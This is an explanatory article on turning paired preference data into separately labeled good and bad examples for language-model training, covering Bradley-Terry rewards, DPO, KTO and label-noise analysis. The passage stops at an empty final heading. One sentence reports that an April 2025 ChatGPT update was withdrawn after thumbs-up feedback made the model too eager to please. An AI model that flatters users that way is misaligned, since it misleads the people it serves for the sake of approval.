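# Splitting Preference Pairs into Separate Good and Bad Labels for Training Language Models

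## What are paired and unpaired preference data, and how is one turned into the other?

Preference data record people's judgments of a language model's responses. Developers use the data late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make the responses people like more probable and the ones they dislike less probable. The data can be paired or unpaired. A preference pair holds one prompt and two responses, the one the judge preferred (the chosen response) and the other one (the rejected response). An unpaired record holds one prompt, one response and a verdict on that response alone, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

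Some training methods use pairs of responses, and others use individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable. A developer who has pairs but wants to use the second kind of method can split each pair into two separate examples, labeling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Splitting takes one line of code, but it loses information. Explaining what is lost requires a little of the mathematics that developers normally apply to pairs.

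### How people collect each kind

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second person would often have marked a pair the other way.

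Other projects collect one comparison at a time. The Helpful and Harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic (HH for short) contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written responses and a label marking the one a human preferred. The judge can also be a model. In UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, GPT-4 scores the responses, and developers derive pairs from the scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of five widely used public collections of pairs, reports that the chosen and rejected responses sometimes have the same score, so the choice of winner is arbitrary.

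Single verdicts come mostly from deployed products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can leave on a response from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. They built a million examples from this traffic, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. A 0 usually means that the user did nothing, which is weaker evidence than a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and it thinks the new signal probably contributed. OpenAI also collects side-by-side comparisons when it tests a new model on a small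 share of users, so one product can yield both paired and unpaired data.

A developer learns from a thumbs-up that a response satisfied a user by whatever standard that user had in mind. A pair shows only which of two responses was preferred, so both may have been excellent or both useless.

Paired and unpaired data also differ in their prompts. The two responses in a pair always share a prompt, but the liked and disliked responses in a product's logs may come from different ones. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a deployed model that is good at writing and bad at coding. Writing prompts will dominate its thumbs-up data, and coding prompts will dominate its thumbs-down data.

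### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs one. Developers get it from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. To fit the scores to comparisons they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

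Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, developers train the reward model to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

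averaged over the dataset. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and it grows when the scores are in the wrong order.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so their overall level is free. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone and add it to every score:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+f(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+f(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

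If two answers to a tax question score 2 and 1, the better answer is predicted to win 73% of the time, and adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that. The shift can differ from prompt to prompt, say plus 100 for the tax question and minus 7 for a request for a poem, without changing any predicted comparison in the dataset. The part of a score that depends only on the prompt is the prompt baseline, and comparing answers to the same prompt can't determine it, however many comparisons there are. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats reward functions that differ only in their prompt baselines as equivalent.

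Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this freedom by adding a constant to their reward model before starting reinforcement learning, so that answers written by the contractors scored zero on average. Because the same constant applies to the whole dataset, it doesn't make scores for the tax question comparable with scores for the poem.

When scores are fitted to single verdicts, however, adding a constant to them changes the predictions. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the probability that a response gets a heart. Such a classifier normally passes one score through the logistic function, with no second score to subtract, so a score of 1 means a 73% chance of a heart and a score of 101 means near certainty. The classifier therefore has to learn the prompt baseline from the data. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, including personal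 writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot, so their classifier's predictions presumably depend partly on the topic.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

A language model trained to maximize a reward model's score and nothing else will drift toward text unlike anything the judges saw, where the score is unreliable. Developers therefore charge it for drifting. They keep a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, the reference model, and look for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

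$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive when they differ. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Researchers have usually done this maximization with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model on numerical rewards.

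The problem has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. The prompt baseline $f(x)$ cancels here too, because adding it to the reward multiplies both $Z(x)$ and the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor.

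### The implied reward and DPO

Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of this solution and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implied reward. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model and negative for one that training has made less likely. The second term depends on the prompt alone, so it is a prompt baseline and cancels in any Bradley-Terry comparison, taking the troublesome $Z(x)$ with it. What remains is a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

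$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u_w - u_l)\big], \qquad u_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the implied rewards of the chosen and the rejected response, with the log of each ratio written as a difference of logs. The DPO loss is thus the earlier reward-model loss with implied rewards in place of scores. At the start of training, both implied rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The implied rewards become 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had become four times as likely and the probability of the rejected one had not changed, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two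 implied rewards.

The size of each response's update also depends on the other response in the pair. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implied reward minus the chosen response's. The weight is 0.88 when the rejected response's reward is higher by 2 and 0.12 when it is lower by 2, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

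### One record, before and after

The company Hugging Face maintains TRL, an open-source library for this stage of training. The documentation for version 1.12.0, in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, includes a function called `unpair_preference_dataset` and a toy dataset to show what it does. One of its records is this pair:

| prompt | chosen | rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue. | green. |

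After the split there are two rows:

| prompt | completion | label |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue. | True |
| The sky is | green. | False |

The toy dataset has two pairs, so the function returns four rows. In general, $n$ pairs become $2n$ examples, with $n$ chosen responses in a desirable pool and $n$ rejected responses in an undesirable pool. The function copies any extra columns in the original record, such as the annotator's name, into both rows.

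Splitting a pair into two rows preserves all of its text. Both rows keep the prompt, so if each prompt occurs in only one pair, matching rows by prompt recovers the original pairs. A loss computed on each row separately doesn't use this link between the rows.

Splitting a ranking can give the same response both labels. If a contractor ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and all six of the resulting pairs are split, the twelve rows contain A three times as True and D three times as False. B appears twice as True and once as False, and C once as True and twice as False. B has a False label only because it ranked below A, even though the contractor never called it bad.

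TRL users may split their data without calling the function, because the library's trainer for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) converts pairs automatically. KTO is the best-known loss for single labels, and it compares each response with a shared reference point instead of a partner. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation specifies unpaired data as the required format, but the trainer also accepts pairs and labels every chosen response True and every rejected one False. For imbalanced data, the same page recommends reweighting the two labels until the ratio of desirable to undesirable is between 1:1 and 4:3. Newly split pairs have a 1:1 ratio, so the default weights already meet this recommendation.

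### Why people split pairs

Researchers split pairs into single labels mostly because the data they can download is in a different format from the data companies can gather cheaply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *KTO* that the standard academic datasets consist of preferences because the methods that had worked best until then required them. Pairs are plentiful, and one of the five collections in *When Data is the Algorithm* has 272,898 of them. Products, by contrast, generate single verdicts during normal use, and Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO betting that a larger volume of such data would make up for a weaker signal. To test this on public data, they had to split pairs.

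*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names KTO and Jung and colleagues' Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) as the two representative losses for single labels. To compare either one with DPO on the same data, researchers have to split each preference pair into two separately labeled examples. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) did this for KTO in *Humanline* and doubled its batch size so that both methods took the same number of training steps.

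They also split pairs that they had built themselves. In the version of their experiment that used fresh data, the model generated eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.01. For KTO, they then split each pair into separate good and bad examples. They report that this worked better in practice than labelling responses directly by whether the score was above or below some threshold. One plausible reason is that splitting pairs puts every prompt into the good and bad pools equally often, which thresholds do not guarantee.

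Splitting also lets a developer combine old comparisons and new thumbs data in one training set, because the rows now have the same three fields. But the labels differ in meaning: True on a thumbs row means that a user approved of the response, while True on a split row means that the response was preferred to one particular alternative. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by training one reward model on hearts and another on expert comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They combined the two only during reinforcement learning, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts.

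Ethayarajh and colleagues convert pairs by assuming that chosen responses come from a distribution of desirable responses and rejected ones from a distribution of undesirable responses, which they call "a naive assumption, made for the sake of simplicity". The judge only chose between two responses to the same prompt, but the split labels each response as good or bad in absolute terms. This may discard information that a model could have learned from the pair.

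## What does splitting a pair assume about where the responses came from?

The KTO loss has one formula for responses drawn from the distribution of desirable answers to a prompt and another for those drawn from the distribution of undesirable answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are already sorted this way, but pairs fit the loss only under the naive assumption that the preferred response came from the desirable distribution and the rejected one from the undesirable distribution. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that "a more complex deconstruction of preferences into binary feedback" would work better, and leave it to future work.

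Splitting a preference pair into separate labels assumes that the winning response is good and the losing one is bad, that the two responses were drawn independently, and that the desirable and undesirable pools have the same distribution of prompts. Each assumption can fail even if the others hold.

### From "better" to "good"

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines the information in a set of pairs as the probability that a judge prefers one response to another for a given prompt. This probability doesn't determine how good either response is. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, contrasts pairs whose responses score 9 and 7 with pairs whose responses score 3 and 1. Splitting these pairs labels the response that scored 7 as undesirable and the one that scored 3 as desirable. Absolute quality matters even to DPO, which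 doesn't use the scores. With score margins controlled, DPO training did 9.35 points better overall on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 than on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

Some comparisons don't fit any absolute scale. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that relative judgments can be intransitive and can depend on which other responses are available. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, splitting gives each response one True label and one False label.

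Absolute verdicts depend on the grader's standards. Suppose one essay is slightly better than another. A lenient grader passes both, a strict grader fails both, and a grader in between passes only the better one, though all three agree about which is better. In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason to collect comparisons. They then work out how to train an ordinary good-or-bad classifier from comparisons alone, starting by splitting the pairs. Their paper predates KTO and is not about language models, but it gives the clearest account of what the two pools contain.

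### What ends up in each pool

In their setup, every item has a hidden true label, good or bad. The share of good items is $\pi_+$ and the share of bad items is $\pi_- = 1-\pi_+$. Two items come independently from the population, and a labeller who knows both labels accepts the first as the winner unless it is bad and the second is good. In that case, the labeller either drops the pair or reverses it. When the labels match, the winner is whichever item came first.

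The three acceptable cases have probabilities $\pi_+^2$, $\pi_-^2$ and $\pi_+\pi_-$, which add up to $S = 1 - \pi_+\pi_-$. Now split the pairs. Feng and colleagues prove that each pool is a mixture of truly good and truly bad items:

$$\tilde p_+(x) = \frac{\pi_+}{S}\,p_+(x) + \frac{\pi_-^2}{S}\,p_-(x), \qquad \tilde p_-(x) = \frac{\pi_+^2}{S}\,p_+(x) + \frac{\pi_-}{S}\,p_-(x)$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of truly good and truly bad items, and the versions with tildes are the distributions of the desirable and undesirable pools. A bad item enters the desirable pool only when it is preferred to another bad item, so bad items make up $\pi_-^2/S$ of that pool. Similarly, good items make up $\pi_+^2/S$ of the undesirable pool.

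If half of all items are good, each of the three cases has probability 0.25 and $S$ is 0.75, so a third of each pool is mislabeled. If 80% are good, the both-good case has probability 0.64, the both-bad case has probability 0.04, and $S$ is 0.84. About 76% of the undesirable pool is then good (0.64/0.84), while about 5% of the desirable pool is bad (0.04/0.84).

The same errors can also be measured as noise rates, the shares of good and bad items that get the wrong label. A share $\pi_+/(1+\pi_+)$ of the good items ends up in the undesirable pool, and a share $\pi_-/(1+\pi_-)$ of the bad items ends up in the desirable one. Both rates are 33% when half the items are good. When 80% are good, 44% of the good items and 17% of the bad items have the wrong label.

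Preference datasets differ from this process because they have no wrong order: whichever response the judge prefers becomes the chosen one. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* that the process allows only three combinations of labels, so pairs in the fourth have to be dropped or reversed, and that reversing them may produce a different distribution from the one the theory expects. The formulas above assume they are dropped. In a preference dataset, the mixed case instead has probability $2\pi_+\pi_-$, and nothing needs dividing by $S$. Bad responses then make up $\pi_-^2$ of the desirable pool, and good ones make up $\pi_+^2$ of the undesirable pool.

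| Share of responses that are good | Bad in desirable pool, some pairs dropped | Good in undesirable pool, some pairs dropped | Bad in desirable pool, every pair kept | Good in undesirable pool, every pair kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 5% | 64% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 5% | 76% | 4% | 64% |

Keeping every pair helps somewhat, because the extra pairs are the ones with a truly good winner and a truly bad loser. But when most responses are good, most of those labeled undesirable are good whether or not every pair is kept. In a pilot experiment, Wang, Feng and colleagues found that reversing the awkward pairs worked only marginally better than discarding them.

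### Equal and unequal noise

Wrong labels do little harm to a classifier if they affect both classes at the same rate. If every pair is kept, a good item is wrongly labeled False when its opponent is also good and wins what is effectively a coin toss, so the noise rate for good items is $\pi_+/2$. Bad items are wrongly labeled True at a rate of $\pi_-/2$.

Suppose half the items are good, so good and bad items are each mislabeled 25% of the time, and consider an item whose visible features give it a 70% chance of being good. It gets a True label with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, which is closer to 0.5 than 0.70 is, but still above it. An item with an even chance of being good gets True exactly half the time. A classifier that predicts the more likely label therefore draws its boundary in the right place, although it needs more data to find it.

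With 80% of items good, the noise rates are 40% for good items and 10% for bad ones. The same item, with its 70% chance of being good, is labelled True with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the classifier now calls it bad. An item needs an 80% chance of being good to reach a probability of 0.5. In general this threshold equals $\pi_+$, the share of good items, so the classifier calls an item good only if it is more likely to be good than the average item. The threshold is the same if the labeller drops the pairs in the wrong order.

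Feng and colleagues equate training on the naive split with the known method of minimizing the balanced error. The balanced error is the plain average of the error rates on good and bad items, however common each class is. When good items outnumber bad ones four to one, each mistake on a bad item counts four times as much as a mistake on a good one. This weighting suits some applications, but not those where the developer wants as many correct verdicts as possible.

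### The corrected risk

If $\pi_+$ is known, the two mixture equations can be solved for the pure distributions:

$$p_+ = \frac{1}{\pi_+}\big(\tilde p_+ - \pi_-\tilde p_-\big), \qquad p_- = \frac{1}{\pi_-}\big(\tilde p_- - \pi_+\tilde p_+\big)$$

The quantity a classifier $f$ should minimize is its expected loss on correctly labelled items, $\pi_+\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\ell(f(x),+1)] + \pi_-\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[\ell(f(x),-1)]$, where $\ell$ is the loss and the second argument is the label. Substituting gives a version that needs only the two pools:

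$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_+}\big[\ell(f(x),+1) - \pi_+\,\ell(f(x),-1)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p_-}\big[\ell(f(x'),-1) - \pi_-\,\ell(f(x'),+1)\big]$$

For each item, the formula takes the loss under its given label and subtracts a fraction of the loss under the opposite label. With 80% good items, the fraction is 0.8 in the desirable pool and 0.2 in the undesirable pool. Subtracting the opposite loss pushes the classifier in the same direction as the given label does, so desirable items push harder than undesirable ones, which corrects the boundary. For data that keep every pair, the same algebra gives weights in the desirable pool of $(1+\pi_+)/2$ on the loss under the given label and $\pi_+/2$ on the subtracted loss. In the undesirable pool, $\pi_-$ replaces $\pi_+$.

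The formula's subtracted terms can drive the measured loss below zero on a finite dataset, and a flexible network will overfit by making those terms larger. Feng and colleagues fix this by applying a function to parts of the sum so that they can't go negative.

The other problem is that someone has to supply $\pi_+$. In their process, the share of pairs that arrive in an acceptable order is $1-\pi_+\pi_-$, so a developer who records this share can solve for $\pi_+$ if they also know whether good items are in the majority. Preference datasets don't record this share. An error in the assumed $\pi_+$ can also affect the classifier's accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues study a related method that also uses how much likelier one item is to be good than the other, and they prove a bound on the classifier's excess error that grows in proportion to the error in $\pi_+$.

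### The experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the naive split against their corrections on eight standard datasets converted to two-class problems. They ran each method five times at $\pi_+$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and gave every method the true value. The table shows mean accuracy for linear classifiers on the four smaller datasets, three of handwritten digits and one of short business descriptions. The "corrected" column shows results for the formula above, without the safeguard against negative values.

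| Dataset | Share good | Naive split | Corrected | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| USPS | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.899 | 0.937 |
| Pendigits | 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Pendigits | 0.8 | 0.634 | 0.883 | 0.894 |
| Optdigits | 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.869 |
| Optdigits | 0.8 | 0.554 | 0.874 | 0.888 |
| CNAE-9 | 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.763 | 0.787 |
| CNAE-9 | 0.8 | 0.621 | 0.840 | 0.840 |

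With equal noise, the naive split roughly ties with the correction on three of the four datasets. The theory doesn't explain the exception, Pendigits. With unequal noise, the naive split falls behind the correction by 17 to 32 points. If the test set also had 80% good items, a classifier that labeled every item good would have scored 0.80 and beaten the naive split on all four datasets.

The results with neural networks are harder to interpret. The naive split came last on all four larger image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, it scored 0.457 even with half the items good, which is worse than guessing. A network trained on labels that are right two-thirds of the time should do better than chance even if it memorizes every error. Feng and colleagues attribute the instability of these runs to overfitting, but overfitting alone doesn't obviously produce a score below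 one half, so the linear results are better evidence about the split.

Feng and colleagues generated single items and flipped their labels at the calculated noise rates, without having anyone compare responses. Their results therefore show the effect of such noise, but not that human comparisons produce it. Human comparisons probably produce somewhat different noise. When both responses are good, the simulated labeller picks a winner at random, whereas a person usually picks the better one. The good responses in the undesirable pool would then be mostly the weaker good ones, and a correction that assumes random flips would no longer cancel the label errors exactly.

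The simulated pairs also come from the whole population of responses, as if a judge were comparing an answer about tax law with a poem. In real preference pairs, both responses answer the same prompt, which makes the mislabelling worse.

### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Splitting automatically meets the assumption about prompts, because every pair puts its prompt into each pool once. A classifier therefore can't tell the pools apart by topic, though it could with the thumbs data from a chatbot that writes well and codes badly. But splitting also labels half the rows for every prompt desirable, whether the model nearly always answers that prompt well or nearly always fails.

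Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs for two prompts. The model's responses are good 80% of the time when the prompt asks for the capital of Norway and 20% of the time when it asks for a difficult proof. If every pair is kept, 64% of the rows labeled undesirable for the Norway prompt are good, and 64% of the rows labeled desirable for the proof are bad. Across both prompts, 34% of the rows with each label are mislabeled. The formula for pairs drawn across the population would give 25%, because half of all responses are good.

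The extra 9 points are the variance in the share of good responses across prompts. For a single prompt, a fraction $\pi_+^2$ of the undesirable pool is good, and averaging this over prompts gives the square of the average share plus the variance. In the extreme case, where each prompt's responses are either all good or all bad, half of each pool has the wrong label. The labels then carry no information about absolute quality, even though each comparison may have been sensible.

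In this example, the boundary between True and False labels differs by prompt, which causes problems even though the two pools are equally noisy overall. A response to the Norway prompt with a 70% chance of being good gets a True label 45% of the time. A proof with a 30% chance of being good gets one 55% of the time, so the worse response is more often labelled desirable. A single correction for the whole dataset can't fix this because the two prompts need shifts in opposite directions, though some losses reweight examples to allow for unequal prompts.

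### Independent draws

Developers often sample both responses independently from the same model. The judge's choice then makes their labels dependent, because a pair always yields exactly one True and one False. In the original process, where half the items are good, a bad item never beats a good one. Drawing one item independently from each of the winner and loser pools would produce a bad "winner" and a good "loser" one time in nine.

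When the loss is a sum of one term per row, the dependence between a pair's two rows doesn't bias the average, which depends only on what the good and bad pools contain. But splitting the pair gives up a comparison between its two responses, which would have cancelled the prompt baseline.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on data with only one response per prompt, which they describe as removing any trace of paired preferences. This removes the dependence between rows, but each remaining label still came from a comparison with the discarded response. A good response that lost to a better one is therefore still marked undesirable.

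In some datasets, even the responses aren't independent of each other. To build the safety dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) generated one response to each prompt at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes the output more varied. They then selected responses that were good and unlike each other.

### How far the pools overlap in practice

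A few datasets include absolute scores alongside comparisons, which lets us measure the overlap. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings on a seven-point scale for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. About 80% scored above 4. If a score above 4 counts as good, this is the 80% case in the first table, and nearly two-thirds of the responses that splitting labels undesirable would be good. For UltraFeedback, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a mean judge score of 4.75 for chosen responses and 3.81 for rejected ones. The averages differ by less than a point, though they don't give the exact overlap.

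In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5 and then state a preference. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness scores, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those. The researchers dropped pairs with no clear preference. By these figures, splitting the remaining pairs into good and bad pools would separate two equally rated responses in roughly 16% of cases.

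Their annotators could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but they couldn't call two responses equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice. Dropping the invalid pairs keeps some bad responses out of the desirable pool but leaves good responses in the undesirable one. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), keeps the "neither" option for pairs in which both responses score 1 or 2.

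The two studies reached different results on how well ratings predict preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in scores in HelpSteer2. Bansal and colleagues found that the ratings implied a different ranking from the stated preference in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The HelpSteer2 annotators gave ratings and preferences in one sitting, and the researchers averaged across people. Bansal and colleagues collected the two separately and counted a disagreement whenever one showed a tie and the other a preference. Their human annotators also agreed with each other on only 62.7% of rankings.

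In safety data, a chosen response can be unsafe and a rejected one can be safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label every response in two popular datasets as safe or unsafe. The judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time on 200 other responses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

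These counts also allow a rough check of the mixture theory on real comparisons. Averaging over chosen and rejected responses, about 10% of PKU-SafeRLHF responses and 90% of HH responses were safe. Squaring the relevant shares gives the overlap to expect if every pair is kept and all prompts are alike:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF, measured | PKU-SafeRLHF, expected | HH, measured | HH, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
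| Chosen but unsafe | 82.2% | 81% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Rejected but safe | 2.1% | 1% | 87.2% | 82% |

The fit for PKU-SafeRLHF is close. In both HH pools, the share of responses of the wrong kind is about 6 percentage points higher than expected. Prompts of unequal difficulty would produce such an excess, because a minority of HH prompts invite harm and both responses to such a prompt are often unsafe. Some of the excess comes instead from the roughly 2% of HH pairs in which the judge preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

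A response's safety is different from its overall quality. In one HH pair that Kumar and colleagues print, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected response is a polite refusal. In other pairs, a safe response may have lost because it was useless, and a developer training a helpful model would then be right to label it undesirable. Clinicians' judgments show a similar gap between preference and safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared answers to medical questions and rated each one on safety criteria. In 19.8% of 5,168 comparisons, the answer a clinician chose had no advantage on any of the criteria by that clinician's own ratings.

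Pairs whose two responses have the same label can hurt training even when nobody splits them. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a release of PKU-SafeRLHF with over 300,000 pairs, sorted into safe-safe, safe-unsafe and unsafe-unsafe, the three cases in the theory. Adding the safe-safe and unsafe-unsafe pairs made a safety reward model worse, so the researchers kept only the 51,166 mixed pairs and added 20,034 safe-unsafe pairs of their own. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports a much higher safety rate for DPO after removing pairs with the same safety label.

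Both filters depend on a label that comparisons cannot supply. Ji and colleagues collected it directly by recording whether each response is safe and, if not, how severe the harm is. They stored these labels separately from the preferences. A developer with such data can sort responses by their safety labels, so an unsafe response goes into the undesirable pool even if it was preferred to a worse one.

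## What does a model trained on split labels learn, and what can it no longer learn?

Feng and colleagues assume that each response has a hidden good-or-bad label, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assigns it a reward that can take any value. Under that model, a split label still records whether a response was preferred to the one it happened to be paired with.

### The chance of beating a random opponent

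Suppose a developer draws both responses to a prompt $x$ independently from the same source. The opponent distribution $\mu(y' \mid x)$ gives the probability that a response's opponent is $y'$. A response $y$ then gets the label True with probability

$$w(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)$$

A classifier that passes a score $s$ through the logistic function has the lowest average log loss when $\sigma(s)$ equals this probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it therefore learns

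$$s^*(x,y) = \log \frac{w(y \mid x)}{1 - w(y \mid x)}$$

which is the log-odds that $y$ beats a random opponent. The same number is the log of the ratio between $y$'s share of the desirable pool and its share of the undesirable pool.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose training reward models this way, with each response and its label as a separate example and the classifier's score as the reward. They prove that this score is never lower than the Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant. That bound doesn't guarantee that the scores rank responses in the right order, but the definition of the score does if responses to the same prompt face the same opponents. The response with the higher Bradley-Terry reward is more likely to beat each opponent, so its average chance of winning is higher, and so is its score.

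The spacing between scores does change, and an analogy from *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) helps explain why. Comparing one item with another is like giving the first a test whose difficulty is the strength of the second. A split label records whether the response passed but not how hard the test was.

### Three responses with known rewards

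Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response beats one whose reward is 2 lower 88% of the time, and one whose reward is 4 lower 98% of the time. If each response is equally likely to be compared with any of the three, including a copy of itself, the best response wins with probability (0.50 + 0.88 + 0.98)/3, or 79%. The log-odds of winning are then 1.31 for the best response, 0 for the middle one and −1.31 for the worst, so the gaps between adjacent responses shrink from 2 to 1.31.

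If 80% of draws are the weak response and 10% are each of the other two, the middle response is usually compared with a worse one and gets the desirable label 77% of the time. If 80% of draws are the strong response instead, the middle response gets that label only 23% of the time, even though its quality is the same.

| Opponents | Strong response (reward 2) | Middle response (reward 0) | Weak response (reward −2) |
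|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 79% desirable, score 1.31 | 50% desirable, score 0 | 21% desirable, score −1.31 |
| 80% weak | 92% desirable, score 2.49 | 77% desirable, score 1.19 | 41% desirable, score −0.35 |
| 80% strong | 59% desirable, score 0.35 | 23% desirable, score −1.19 | 8% desirable, score −2.49 |

With enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover both gaps of 2 from any of these three datasets. The split scores keep the order in every row, but with mostly weak opponents the top gap is 1.30 and the bottom gap is 1.54, and with mostly strong opponents those two values are swapped.

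Large gaps shrink the most. If the rewards were 200, 0 and −200 and the opponents equally likely, the strong response would win every comparison except those with its own copy, which it would win half the time. It would therefore win 5 comparisons in 6, giving it a score of 1.61. Exact copies are rare among long responses, but responses with nearly equal rewards have the same effect.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same maximum. That holds for a developer who samples many responses and keeps the best one, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, because the ideal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalizing.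 If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal model gives the strong response 87% of the time under the true rewards and 74% under the split scores. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.66 would correct this case because both gaps shrank by the same factor. With unequal gaps, no single $\beta$ restores the original rewards.

### When splitting preserves the rewards exactly

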